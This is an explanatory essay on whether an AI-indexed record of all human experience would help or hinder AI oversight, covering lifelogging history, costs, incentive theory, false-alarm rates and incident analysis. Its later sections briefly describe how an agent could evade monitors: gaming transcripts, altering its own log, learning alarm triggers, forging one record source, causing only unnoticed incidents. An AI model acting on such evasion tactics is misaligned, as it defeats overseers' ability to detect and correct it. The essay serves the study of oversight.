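# Whether an AI-indexed record of all human experience would help or hinder oversight of AI

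## The proposed record and the work of overseeing AI

People who oversee artificial intelligence try to find out what an AI system has done, compare it with what its makers promised or the law requires, and intervene when the two differ. An AI system can run thousands of tasks at once, at any hour, and people watch only a small fraction of them live, so overseers usually work afterwards from whatever records the system's operator kept.

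The proposed record would store nearly everything people and machines do, and AI systems would fill, organise and search it. No such record exists. It might make misbehaving AI much easier to catch. But it might also fill up with forged entries, change how people and machines behave, and give whoever runs it so much power that oversight ends up worse than before.

### The record and the index

The record is a hypothetical store of sound, pictures, messages, commands and sensor readings, each with a time and a source. The index is the layer that AI builds on top so that people can search the record, read summaries of it and follow links between entries.

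For an hour-long board meeting, the record holds the audio, while the index might hold one line saying that the board approved a product release. Suppose the board approved it on condition that the product passed a safety test, and the summarising model dropped the condition. Anyone who searches the index will get the wrong answer, and only someone who goes back to the audio will notice. Hardly anyone will, because there is too much audio to listen to, which is why the index exists.

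The index controller is whoever decides what goes into the record, who may search it and what gets deleted. It could be a company, a government agency or a court, and which of them to trust is an old political question. A tamper-evident log offers some protection against a dishonest controller because outsiders can detect later changes to its entries.

Parts of the machine side already exist. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools such as a browser or a command line. Its operator can keep an activity log, a record of the system's inputs, outputs and tool use. The log of a single run is called a transcript. Some transcripts include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. This is the closest thing in a transcript to a stated motive, though a model can act on considerations it never writes down.

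### Three jobs of oversight

In an audit, someone other than a system's operator checks whether the system meets stated requirements. Suppose a hospital says that its AI never renews a prescription without a doctor's approval. An auditor picks a thousand renewals at random and looks for an earlier approval of each one. If an approval is missing, the doctor may never have given it, or the hospital's software may have failed to save it. Auditors worry most about gaps like this, and a fuller record would leave fewer of them.

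Incident investigation means reconstructing what an AI system did and why. Suppose an agent tidying a company's servers deletes the customer database. The investigator starts at the delete command and reads the transcript backwards to find the cause, which might be a file the agent mistook for an old backup or a web page where an attacker had planted an instruction. The investigator already knows roughly when and where to look, so the size of the record matters less here than its detail.

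Anomaly detection is the automatic flagging of activity that departs from an expected pattern. If an agent that maintains a shop's website began opening files of staff passwords one night, software that compares the night's activity with months of ordinary maintenance would raise an alarm. Because nobody has told the software where to look, its usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all cases in which the thing searched for is present, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged. Suppose a company produces a million transcripts a day, and ten of them contain an attempted theft. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts will also produce about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. Adding more harmless activity to the record would increase the number of false alarms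 without increasing the number of thefts caught.

### Four scopes

"Nearly everything" covers a wide range of possible systems. Four scopes, each of which contains the one above it, mark out the range:

1. The AI-log scope holds the activity logs of AI systems and nothing else.
2. The user scope adds people's dealings with AI, such as their questions, the files they upload and the instructions they give to agents.
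3. The organisation scope adds the internal communications of the organisations that build or run AI, including email, chat and meetings.
4. The full scope adds everything that people see, hear and do.

In the case of the deleted database, the AI logs show the investigator which command the agent ran and which steps led up to it. The user scope adds the employee's instruction to clear out anything old. The organisation scope adds an engineer's email from a month earlier, warning that the agent had more access than it needed, and the manager's reply. The full scope adds a conversation by the coffee machine in which the manager told the engineer to drop the subject.

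In this example, the AI logs establish what the agent did, and the wider scopes mostly explain why people let it. In other cases, only a wider scope would contain any evidence. An agent could persuade someone by telephone to act on its behalf, or a person could run a model on a private computer that keeps no logs. But from the organisation scope outwards, most of the added material concerns people, who may give up lawful activity because somebody may observe them. Researchers call this a chilling effect.

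### Earlier plans to record a life

In *As We May Think*, Vannevar Bush (1945) imagined a machine in which a person would keep "all his books, records, and communications" and consult them at great speed. Bush, who directed the office in charge of US wartime research, named it the Memex and designed it around microfilm. Scientific American's *A Digital Life* describes a desk with a keyboard, a microphone and several display surfaces, plus a camera that the user could wear on the forehead while away from the desk. Bush also wanted links between items, modeled on the way one thought calls up another. Those links amount to an index, though the Memex's owner would have had to build them by hand.

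When Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell wrote the Scientific American article in 2007, they had spent six years at Microsoft Research working on a digital version, MyLifeBits, with Bell as its subject. The system saved his telephone calls, the web pages he visited, his instant messages, his location and which window was at the front of his screen. A wearable camera, the SenseCam, took a picture whenever its sensors detected a warm body or a marked change in the light. After six years the archive held more than 300,000 records in about 150 gigabytes.

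That works out at 25 gigabytes a year, about a hundredth of what continuous low-quality video of one person's waking hours would take up. In an interview with Knies, in *Total Recall*, Bell said that he and Gemmell did not record their daily activities with the camera, even though it caught the public's imagination. He also said that once he was saving everything, he realised he had a search problem.

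The two men wanted the archive to be for its owner alone. Gemmell told Knies they were interested in a "Swiss data bank", with storage that would let the owner plausibly deny that something existed. An auditor would want something close to the opposite, with access for people other than the owner and storage that made a record's existence hard to deny.

In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited bids for LifeLog, a system that would record one person's purchases, calls, messages, reading, movements and physiological data, and infer the person's plans and goals from them. DARPA cancelled the project in February 2004, after critics raised privacy concerns. An investigator studying an AI agent similarly tries to infer its intentions from a record of its behaviour.

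By 2010 the researchers Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker had reviewed the evidence on whether "total capture" of this sort helped people, and they were sceptical. SenseCam pictures helped people recollect their days, but the benefit dropped quickly after three months. Recordings of lectures did not significantly improve students' grades. People with thousands of digital photographs never opened most of them, and better search tools did not consistently make people search more. Narrower systems fared better. Filochat, which let people use their own digital notes to find what was said in a meeting, beat both the Dictaphone and pen and paper in laboratory tests and in a field trial at Hewlett-Packard. Sellen and Whittaker wanted designers to find out what people have trouble remembering and record that.

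It is debatable how much of this applies to oversight. Sellen and Whittaker asked whether archives help their owners remember, but an overseer has different needs. An archive that nobody opens for ten years can still be useful after an accident. AI has also taken over much of the tedious work of searching. But two of their points still seem to apply. Different kinds of data need different sensors, so someone always has to choose what to capture, and the record is never complete. Stored data also serves only as a cue to memory. A photograph of lunch with friends may bring back a real memory, or it may only lead someone to infer that they were there. An investigator reading a transcript has no memory of the events to bring back and can only infer what happened.

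MyLifeBits and LifeLog each followed one person. James Somers' Nautilus essay *What Searchable Speech Will Do To You* comes closer to describing a shared record. Somers predicted a common store of transcribed speech, much of it public, which advertisers, lawyers and academics would mine. He expected people to drift into it, partly through voice-controlled gadgets they had bought for other reasons.

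### Recording products in late 2026

Devices of roughly this kind are now on sale. Amazon's Bee bracelet costs $75, and a version that clips to the back of a phone costs $100. "They listen to your whole day," Amazon's devices chief, Panos Panay, said at the launch (Reuters, *Amazon launches two new portable AI listening devices*, 2026). The devices transcribe meetings and everyday conversations, then suggest follow-up actions (CBS News, *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*, 2026).

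Apple's latest watch has similar features. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes two: Live Rewind, which transcribes the last 15 seconds of speech, and Siri Recap, which covers conversations throughout the day. *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Siri Recap is on, a model listens for speech and sends condensed text to Apple's cloud, and people nearby get no cue. In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) tried the watch and found that it had captured conversations he took no part in. Tangermann reports that these included a barista's chat with other customers, including the city where someone's girlfriend's family lived.

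Meta is following with the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device that takes meeting notes. It starts when the user presses it rather than listening all day. At the start of December 2026, Meta was still showing buyers a "Notify me" button.

Video is further behind. Tang (2026), in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, reports that shipments of AI glasses more than tripled in the first half of the year. TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports much slower growth, but its figures, from the market researcher IDC, cover a different category, smart eyewear, and only the second quarter. IDC counted 3.547 million pairs that quarter, or one for every 2,300 people alive. Even if every owner filmed all day, the footage would fall far short of a record of humanity.

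Several of these products keep a kind of index and discard the record beneath it, which matters to an overseer who needs to check the index. In *Bee Here Now*, Siegler (2026) describes a hotel charging him for a drink he had not ordered. His Bee had summarized his conversation with the bartender, and the summary agreed with his memory. But he had only the summary, so the hotel could not have checked it against the audio. He concedes that such summaries may not be fully accurate and that someone could probably manipulate them. Siegler says the device can also make recordings, while Reuters reports that Amazon does not store audio.

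Amazon also deletes the data after 14 days unless the user pays $12 a month, so an investigator who hears of an incident in the third week may find nothing left. Apple removes information that would identify the speakers, which protects their privacy but makes the summaries worse. Tangermann reports that one reviewer's watch summarised the TikTok videos she was watching as if they were events in her life. A company that wanted to serve investigators would have to reverse most of these choices, which would make its product far more intrusive.

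### What storing and indexing everything would cost

A rough estimate shows which scopes anyone could afford. It assumes 8.2 billion people, each awake for 16 hours a day. Speech of usable quality needs about 24 kilobits a second, and low-quality video about 1 megabit a second. Indexing is measured in tokens because AI companies commonly charge by the token. A token is a word or part of a word or, in video, a small piece of the picture. The estimate also assumes that processing a million tokens costs $0.10, that a person speaks 27,000 tokens a day, and that video comes to 100 tokens a second.

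| | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per person per year | 63 gigabytes | 2.6 terabytes |
| Storage for everyone per year | 0.5 zettabytes | 21.5 zettabytes |
| Tokens per person per day | 27,000 | 5.8 million |
| Indexing cost per person per year | about $1 | about $210 |
| Indexing cost for everyone per year | about $8 billion | about $1.7 trillion |

A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes.

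These inputs are assumptions, not suppliers' quotations, so they could be wrong. The speech figure is the easiest to test. Nautilus quotes the psychologist Megan Robbins as finding that people talk for about 40% of their waking lives, or 6.4 hours a day. Her volunteers wear a device that records about 30 seconds of sound five times an hour. Somebody who spoke at 150 words a minute for 6.4 hours without a pause would produce about 77,000 tokens a day, which would raise the world's bill from $8 billion to $23 billion. Real conversation includes pauses and other people's turns, so the assumed 27,000 tokens a day looks reasonable, and even the extreme case does not change the conclusion.

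The token price matters more. At ten times the assumed price, speech would cost $80 billion a year and video $17 trillion. At a tenth of it, video would still cost about $170 billion. The video total is also proportional to the number of tokens the model needs per second. A system that used only occasional still pictures, like those the SenseCam took, would cost far less but would miss whatever happened between them. The speech total also leaves out the cost of transcribing the audio.

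Storing the record would cost less than having AI read it. Bell and Gemmell predicted in Scientific American that by about 2027 a buyer would get 250 terabytes for $600, or $2.40 a terabyte. At that price, disks for a year of the world's speech would cost $1.2 billion, and disks for a year of its video $52 billion. Even at ten times the forecast price, the disks for the video would cost about $520 billion, less than a third of the cost of having AI read it once. Bell likewise found his own archive easier to keep than to make searchable.

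A price per terabyte does not show whether manufacturers could supply enough disks. A year of video would fill 21.5 billion one-terabyte drives, or between two and three for every person alive, not counting backups, and the next year would require as many again. A year of speech would need one such drive for every sixteen people, a very large order that manufacturers could conceivably fill.

The indexing figures also cover only one pass through the recordings. A model that summarises a day of video has to choose what to note, and an auditor may ask a question a year later that nobody anticipated. If the summaries don't contain the answer, the AI has to go through the original material again. This costs almost nothing when the place and hour are known, but an open-ended search of everyone's video costs another $1.7 trillion.

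On these numbers, the AI-log scope is cheap. A transcript of a million tokens takes up a few megabytes and costs ten cents to read. If the model reading it costs a tenth as much per token as the agent it checks, one pass over every transcript adds roughly a tenth to the cost of running the agents. The user scope is affordable too. Even if every person alive exchanged as many words with AI each day as they speak aloud, the index would cost a further $8 billion a year. For the organisation scope, if ten million people work for the organisations in question, indexing a year of all their speech would cost about $10 million.

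A large government or technology company could pay to index the world's speech. Indexing the world's video would cost more than 1% of the world's annual economic output, not counting cameras and storage, and nobody is likely to do it at present prices. But at $210 per person per year, an index controller could have AI read video of every waking hour of a million chosen people for $210 million a year.

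## Theoretical arguments on whether more information improves oversight

Economists have studied oversight since the 1970s as a problem between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it out of the principal's sight. In AI oversight, the principal is whoever oversees the AI system, and the agent can be the system itself or the company that runs it. The best-known result supports giving the principal more information, but later work found conditions under which extra information makes the principal worse off.

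### The informativeness principle

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an agent whose effort nobody else can see. The principal sees only the result, which depends on both effort and luck. Paying more for good results gives the agent a reason to work, but it also exposes the agent to bad luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. If the principal could see the agent's effort, they could require the right amount in the contract.

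Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks down. In the numerical version, the repairman puts in half as much effort when nobody can observe him as he would under full observation, and a combined measure of both parties' welfare falls from 3/4 to 9/16. Holmstrom then supposes that the machine can also fail because of a part outside the repairman's control, and that the principal can find out which part failed. For the same running time, the best contract pays the repairman more if the part that failed was outside his control. Both sides gain, because less of his pay depends on accidents he could not have prevented.

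To say when an extra signal has value, call the result x, the signal y and the agent's action a. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Holmstrom proves that if a signal provides information about the agent's action beyond what the principal can learn from the result, a contract using that signal can make both parties better off. This is called the informativeness principle, and it holds however noisy the signal is.

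Suppose an AI agent cleaning up a server is either careful, meaning it checks what it deletes, or careless, and its overseer initially thinks the two equally likely. Careful agents lose a needed file in 1% of jobs and careless ones in 5%, so a lost file raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 83%. Suppose an activity log also shows whether the agent made a backup first, which careful agents do in 90% of jobs and careless ones in 30%, whether or not they lose a file. If the file is gone and there was no backup, the probability of carelessness rises to 97%. If there was a backup, it falls to 63%. In both cases, the log helps the overseer judge the agent more accurately. The log might also show which of two identical servers the job ran on, but that doesn't help the overseer judge the agent if the scheduling software picked the server at random.

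Most of the full record, such as what a stranger in another city had for breakfast, would be as uninformative about a particular AI agent as the server's name. In Holmstrom's model, useless signals do no harm because the principal can leave them out of the contract, but he assumes that a signal costs nothing to obtain and use. He also points out that his result does not measure how valuable a signal is. The principle is therefore a good reason to keep a backup log, but it can't be used to estimate how much cameras in every kitchen would improve oversight.

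*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) connects this work to a way of ranking information that David Blackwell proposed in the 1950s. In Blackwell's ranking, one source is better than another for every possible decision if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. AI builds the index from the record, so the index can never be more informative than the record, although it is much easier to read. Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. For example, neither a transcript nor a video of the engineer who launched the agent is better for every question.

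Economists have also found limits to the principle. Xia cites an exception where the agent's action changes the agent's own attitude to risk. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* shows that Holmstrom's original version can fail when his mathematical shortcut is invalid, but that a repaired version holds in all but rare cases. For AI, the limits on penalties probably matter more. If the principal is already imposing the harshest penalty available, more evidence of guilt cannot increase it. Nobody can dock an AI agent's wages, but its overseer can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, or a regulator can fine its operator.

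### How observation can produce conformity

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an agent does and seeing the results. The agent in this model is an expert of unknown ability who wants to appear capable.

Prat gives an abstract numerical example that can be applied to a software reviewer who has to say whether a program contains a flaw. Half of all programs do, and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer's impression is always right when the program has a flaw, but only half the time when it doesn't. A poor reviewer's impression is right half the time in either case. Reviewers don't know which kind they are, and whether each program had a flaw becomes known later.

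If the overseer learns only whether the verdict was right, reviewers do best by reporting their honest impression. A right verdict raises the overseer's estimate of the probability that the reviewer is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. Honest verdicts are right 5/8 of the time.

Now let the overseer see the verdict as well. If reviewers were honest, these would be the overseer's estimates that a reviewer is able:

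| | Program had a flaw | Program was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer said "flaw" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Reviewer said "sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

Saying "flaw" is never worse for a reviewer's reputation than saying the program is sound, and is sometimes much better, so even a reviewer who thinks the program is sound says "flaw". Once every reviewer does this, verdicts are right only half the time, and the overseer can no longer tell able reviewers from poor ones.

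This happens only when one impression is much better evidence of ability than the other. If able reviewers could also recognise sound programs at least three-quarters of the time, reviewers would still report honestly, and the overseer would gain from seeing their verdicts.

Holmstrom and Prat reach different conclusions because they give the principal different powers. Holmstrom's principal signs a binding contract that fixes in advance how each observation affects the agent's pay, so the principal can leave out any signal that would distort the agent's behaviour. Prat rules out such contracts. In his model, the overseer judges the reviewer afterwards using everything available, and the reviewer knows this. Once the reviewer has acted, the overseer always gains from looking, even when a promise not to look would have produced better verdicts. A permanent record would make that promise hard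 to believe, because a future overseer could break it years later.

Both sets of assumptions fit some part of AI oversight. A developer that trains a model on a fixed scoring rule is close to Holmstrom's principal. A customer who reads a model's transcripts and then decides whether to replace it is closer to Prat's. An AI model has no career to protect, but developers who keep the versions whose transcripts look competent will tend to end up with versions that produce competent-looking transcripts. Engineers and safety reviewers do have careers, so Prat's argument applies most directly at the organisation scope, where the record would cover their meetings and email.

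In October 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the Fed had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested the effect by comparing newer members, who had more reputation to build, with experienced ones. In the part of the meeting that members prepare for, the newer members used more numbers and covered more topics. In the less scripted discussion of strategy, they interjected and dissented less. They also gained influence over what their colleagues talked about, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that the better preparation mattered at least as much as the conformity. The result is encouraging for recording, but the study measured what members said, not whether they set better interest rates.

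Delaying disclosure may help avoid conformity. Prat shows that the more reliably the overseer sees results, the more of the agent's actions the overseer can watch without causing conformity. That supports sealing records of a discussion until its consequences are known, as Sweden does with the working papers behind public decisions. But Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, show that seeing results can also do damage when some errors are far more serious than others. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program contains a catastrophic flaw. The overseer would want to delay the program, but a reviewer who wants to be proved right will call it sound, because that judgment has a 90% chance of being correct.

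### Measures that become targets

An overseer who can observe more can also reward more of what they observe, and rewarding a measurement can make it less reliable. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark in 1975, about monetary policy. Suppose a developer wants harmless AI agents and counts how often a monitor flags each agent's transcripts. The count may be a decent guide to harmlessness at first, but it can become less reliable once the developer keeps only the agents with the lowest counts.

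*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways that selecting for a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the agent with the lowest alarm count is partly lucky. In extremal Goodhart, the developer pushes the measure beyond the range in which the correlation held, and may select an agent that avoids alarms by doing almost nothing. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length: informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. In adversarial Goodhart, the agent manipulates the measure, perhaps by wording its transcript so that the monitor overlooks the harm. The 2022 experiments did not cover this case because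 the models were too weak to attempt it, but it is not safe to assume that today's models are too weak.

The damage from selecting on an imperfect measure depends on the size of its rare, extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as someone selects for ever-higher scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps improving results. When the errors are independent of the goal and the goal has four times their variance, about 80% of each extra point on the measure is real improvement. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which enormous errors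 are more common than enormous successes and large errors tend to accompany poor results. In that case, the highest scores come almost entirely from error, and the true goal falls towards its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that selection goes from useful to useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common.

An agent that can alter its own log introduces an error this large. The agent gets a perfect safety score, so a developer who keeps only the top scorers will keep it. The informativeness principle also weakens. If an agent can fine-tune everything the principal measures, an extra signal has value only if it improves the principal's estimate of the outcome, and it has no value if the principal can reward the outcome directly.

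None of this is necessarily a reason to record less. Goodhart's law applies when a measure is optimized, so a developer could reserve some logs for auditors and not use them to train or select models. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several measures of the same goal, which should help unless the agent can game them all at once.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect stand-in for what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that stand-in. An imperfect stand-in can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are constrained tightly enough. The full record would certainly contain an astronomical amount of data, but only information about what people want meets the theorem's condition, and footage of what they do is an unreliable guide to that.

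### The probability that an alarm is real

Even if nobody games anything, an overseer who searches a large record has a problem with false alarms. Let H mean that an agent's run is harmful and A that a detector raises an alarm. The overseer wants to know P(H | A), the probability that a run is harmful given an alarm. The probability that a run is both harmful and flagged equals P(A) · P(H | A). It also equals P(H) · P(A | H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

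P(H | A) = P(H) · P(A | H) / [P(H) · P(A | H) + P(not H) · P(A | not H)]

The bottom line is P(A) written out in full, since an alarm can come from a harmful run or a harmless one.

The earlier case assumed a million runs a day, ten of them harmful, and a detector that catches every harmful run with a 1% false-positive rate. If the detector instead catches 95% of harmful runs, it raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day. Roughly one alarm in 1,050 is then real, which is only slightly worse than with a perfect catch rate. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

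Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considered a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all twenty would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. From studies of people who run power stations and paper mills, Axelsson inferred that most operators lose faith in an alarm system once half its alarms are false. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log entries without a matching increase in intrusions.

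AI reviewers don't get bored, so tired operators are less of a concern now. But an AI reviewer that checks the alarms also produces false positives, and it helps only if it can recognise the detector's mistakes. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is too expensive and that ignoring them makes the detector pointless. It analyses policies for waiting before responding. Waiting is worthwhile if more evidence arrives in the meantime, and the value of that evidence depends on its source.

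### Independent and correlated sources

Suppose the overseer also has the server's access log and runs a second detector on it with the same error rates. The detectors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. The overseer acts only when both raise an alarm. Nine of the ten harmful runs trigger both alarms, but only about 100 harmless ones do, so the share of alarms that are real rises to about 8%. A third source of the same quality raises it to about 90%.

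The jumps are so large because each alarm multiplies the odds of harm by 95, the ratio of the 95% catch rate to the 1% false-positive rate. If the odds start at 1 to 99,999, harm is still very unlikely after one alarm but likely after three. However, the system now misses 1.4 harmful runs a day instead of 0.5.

If the detectors make exactly the same mistakes, the second one confirms all 10,000 false alarms and the overseer gains nothing. If their errors only partly overlap, the gain depends on how correlated those errors are. For a false-positive rate p and an error correlation ρ, the probability that both detectors wrongly flag the same harmless run is p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 1%, a correlation of just 0.1 makes the second term about ten times the first.

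| Sources that must all raise an alarm | Harmful runs caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, independent errors | 9.0 | 100 | 8% |
| Three, independent errors | 8.6 | 1 | 90% |
| Two, error correlation 0.21 | 9.1 | 2,200 | 0.4% |
| Two, error correlation 0.56 | 9.3 | 5,600 | 0.2% |
| Two, identical errors | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

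The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested AI models as judges. The lower figure is the average across a panel of ten judges, which together were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The higher figure is the average among the most accurate judges, which made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judging answers differs from monitoring agents, so the table only illustrates the effect that correlations of this size would have.

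Other tests also suggest that AI models' judgments are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about two votes' worth of independent information, that judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and that no weighting scheme could recover the missing information. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

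Using better models does not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that people may come to rely on AI overseers just as those overseers' mistakes become more similar.

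An overseer is more likely to get independent evidence from a different kind of record than from another AI reading of the same one. An agent's transcript, a server's access log and a bank's payment record come from different machines, which fail for different reasons. This is probably the best theoretical argument for extending the record beyond AI logs. The index could undo much of the benefit, though, because if one model summarises all three sources, anything it habitually misreads will be wrong in all three summaries. Using several models would reduce this risk, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* got its best results by mixing the most advanced judges with open-weight models.

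### Linking records and widening the search

Suppose someone applies the original detector to the full scope, treating each day of each person's life as one case. With 8.2 billion people, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 82 million false alarms a day. The average person would come under suspicion three or four times a year. If checking an alarm took ten minutes, checking them all would take about 1.7 million people working full-time, compared with about 200 for the AI agents' runs.

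Some of those person-days would contain real evidence of AI misuse, but nobody knows how many. For a given detector, the share of alarms that are real depends only on the base rate, which is how common such evidence is in the material searched. Widening the search raises that share only if the added material has a higher base rate than the material already covered, and records of ordinary life almost certainly have a lower one.

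With linking, the overseer first runs the detector on the million transcripts and gets about 10,000 alarms. A system then looks up the matching entries in the server's access log for those runs alone, which leaves about 109. Only for these does the overseer look up what the employee told the agent to do. The overseer therefore consults the employee's instructions, the most intrusive source, in about one run in 9,000, and nine out of ten runs still flagged after this last check are real cases.

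However, nobody knows in advance which 109 runs will need the employee's instructions, so someone has to keep the instructions for all million. Narrow searching can therefore still require broad recording, which was also the rationale for collecting US telephone records in bulk. A company could keep only material with a known connection to an agent's run, such as its instructions, permissions and payments. The calculation supports keeping that material, but not everyone's conversations in case one of them turns out to be connected.

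### Working back from a known incident

An investigator who starts from a known incident avoids most of the base-rate problem. Suppose one of the twenty AI agents that had access to a customer database deleted it. Before anyone looks at the evidence, each agent has a 5% chance of being responsible. If the same detector flags one agent's transcript, that agent's probability rises to 83%, and a second, independent alarm raises it to 99.8%. In the daily search, a single alarm was real about one time in a thousand. The probability is higher here because the detector has only nineteen innocent agents to flag by mistake.

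Holmstrom's model allows a principal to oversee an agent without reading every record as it comes in. In one version, the principal pays for extra information only when the result is bad enough. This loses some information, but the savings may outweigh the loss. In another, the principal checks at random, and even rare checks can deter misconduct if they are very accurate and the penalty is very high. Both schemes need records that last until someone asks for them.

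The advantage of starting from an incident lasts only while the list of candidates is short. If the investigators find nothing and start searching the recorded lives of 100,000 customers for a suspicious connection, the detector will flag about 1,000 innocent people, some of whom will have said something that sounds incriminating in hindsight. This approach also doesn't help with incidents that nobody has noticed, and a capable agent might take care to cause only those.

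### What the models leave out

These calculations start from signals that somebody has already extracted. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) models the earlier step, in which the principal turns raw data into performance ratings and more informative ratings cost more. In a record of all human experience, the index would do this step. An overseer with a limited budget has to choose what to extract, and may learn more from reading a few sources carefully than from a cursory summary of everything.

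The calculations also treat the base rate and the detector's error rates as fixed and known. In practice, overseers estimate the catch rate from harmful runs they already know about, and an agent that learns what triggers the alarm can lower that rate. Harmful runs can also be connected. When AI agents act together, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one genuine alarm can lead an investigator to many other runs, so the search may go better than calculated.

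Requiring three sources to agree removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also means that an attacker who can forge one source's record can prevent any alarm. If the overseer instead responded to an alarm from any of the three, an attacker would have to forge all of them, but the overseer would again receive about 30,000 false alarms a day.

Finally, the principal in these models wants only the job done well, while an index controller may want other things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer David Brin approach this problem very differently. The people in the record are also in a weaker position than Holmstrom's agent. The repairman can refuse the job, so the contract has to leave him at least as well off as he would be elsewhere. A person whose conversations enter the record because a neighbour wears a microphone has signed no contract, and nothing in the model protects that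 person from being made worse off.

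## What AI developers already log and what auditors can see

AI developers already keep some of the AI logs that the record would include. They store what customers send to their models and what the models send back, often for about a month, and since late 2026 a few outsiders have been able to look inside two of the companies. These practices provide direct evidence about logging machines but almost none about recording people, because the logs mostly cover people only while they are using an AI system.

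### What an investigator needs

After an air accident, investigators look for a chain of causes that may run from a pilot's slip back to the airline's management. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this approach to AI agents and sorts the causes into three kinds.

System factors exist before anyone gives the agent a job. They include the agent's training, its system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and its scaffolding (the ordinary code that passes text between the model and its tools). Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as a vague request, a tool that is out of service or a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use this term for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent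 thinks as a person does.

One of their examples is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a web application. It might overlook existing code and write a duplicate, or misunderstand subscriptions and never bill customers a second time. It might build its own form for card numbers when the payment company offers a safer one, or leave out the code that handles failed payments. The application's owner may notice only that the payments don't work, but each mistake calls for a different correction.

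The table shows which kinds of cause each item of information can reveal, according to Ezell and colleagues.

| Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | | |
| User's prompts | | Yes | |
| Web pages and other outside information | | Yes | |
| Logs of the scaffolding | Yes | | |
| Chain of thought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
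| Times, locations and identifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | | |
| Scaffolding code and other parts of the system | Yes | | |
| Exact settings, and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool versions, permissions, contents and errors | | Yes | |

The first seven rows cover the activity log, the next three cover system documentation and access, and the last covers tool information. A user could supply only some of this. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users' copies of those conversations showed what Grok wrote, but the cause was a change to the system prompt, which xAI controlled.

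Scaffolding can also mislead an investigator. Suppose a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding cuts off some of the error messages. In a log of the model alone, the agent appears to have missed an obvious problem. The scaffolding's log would show that those messages never reached the model.

Tool information covers things the agent may never have seen. If an agent shops through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't necessarily show whether the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session or what was already in the shopping basket. The user or the shop may be the only one with that information.

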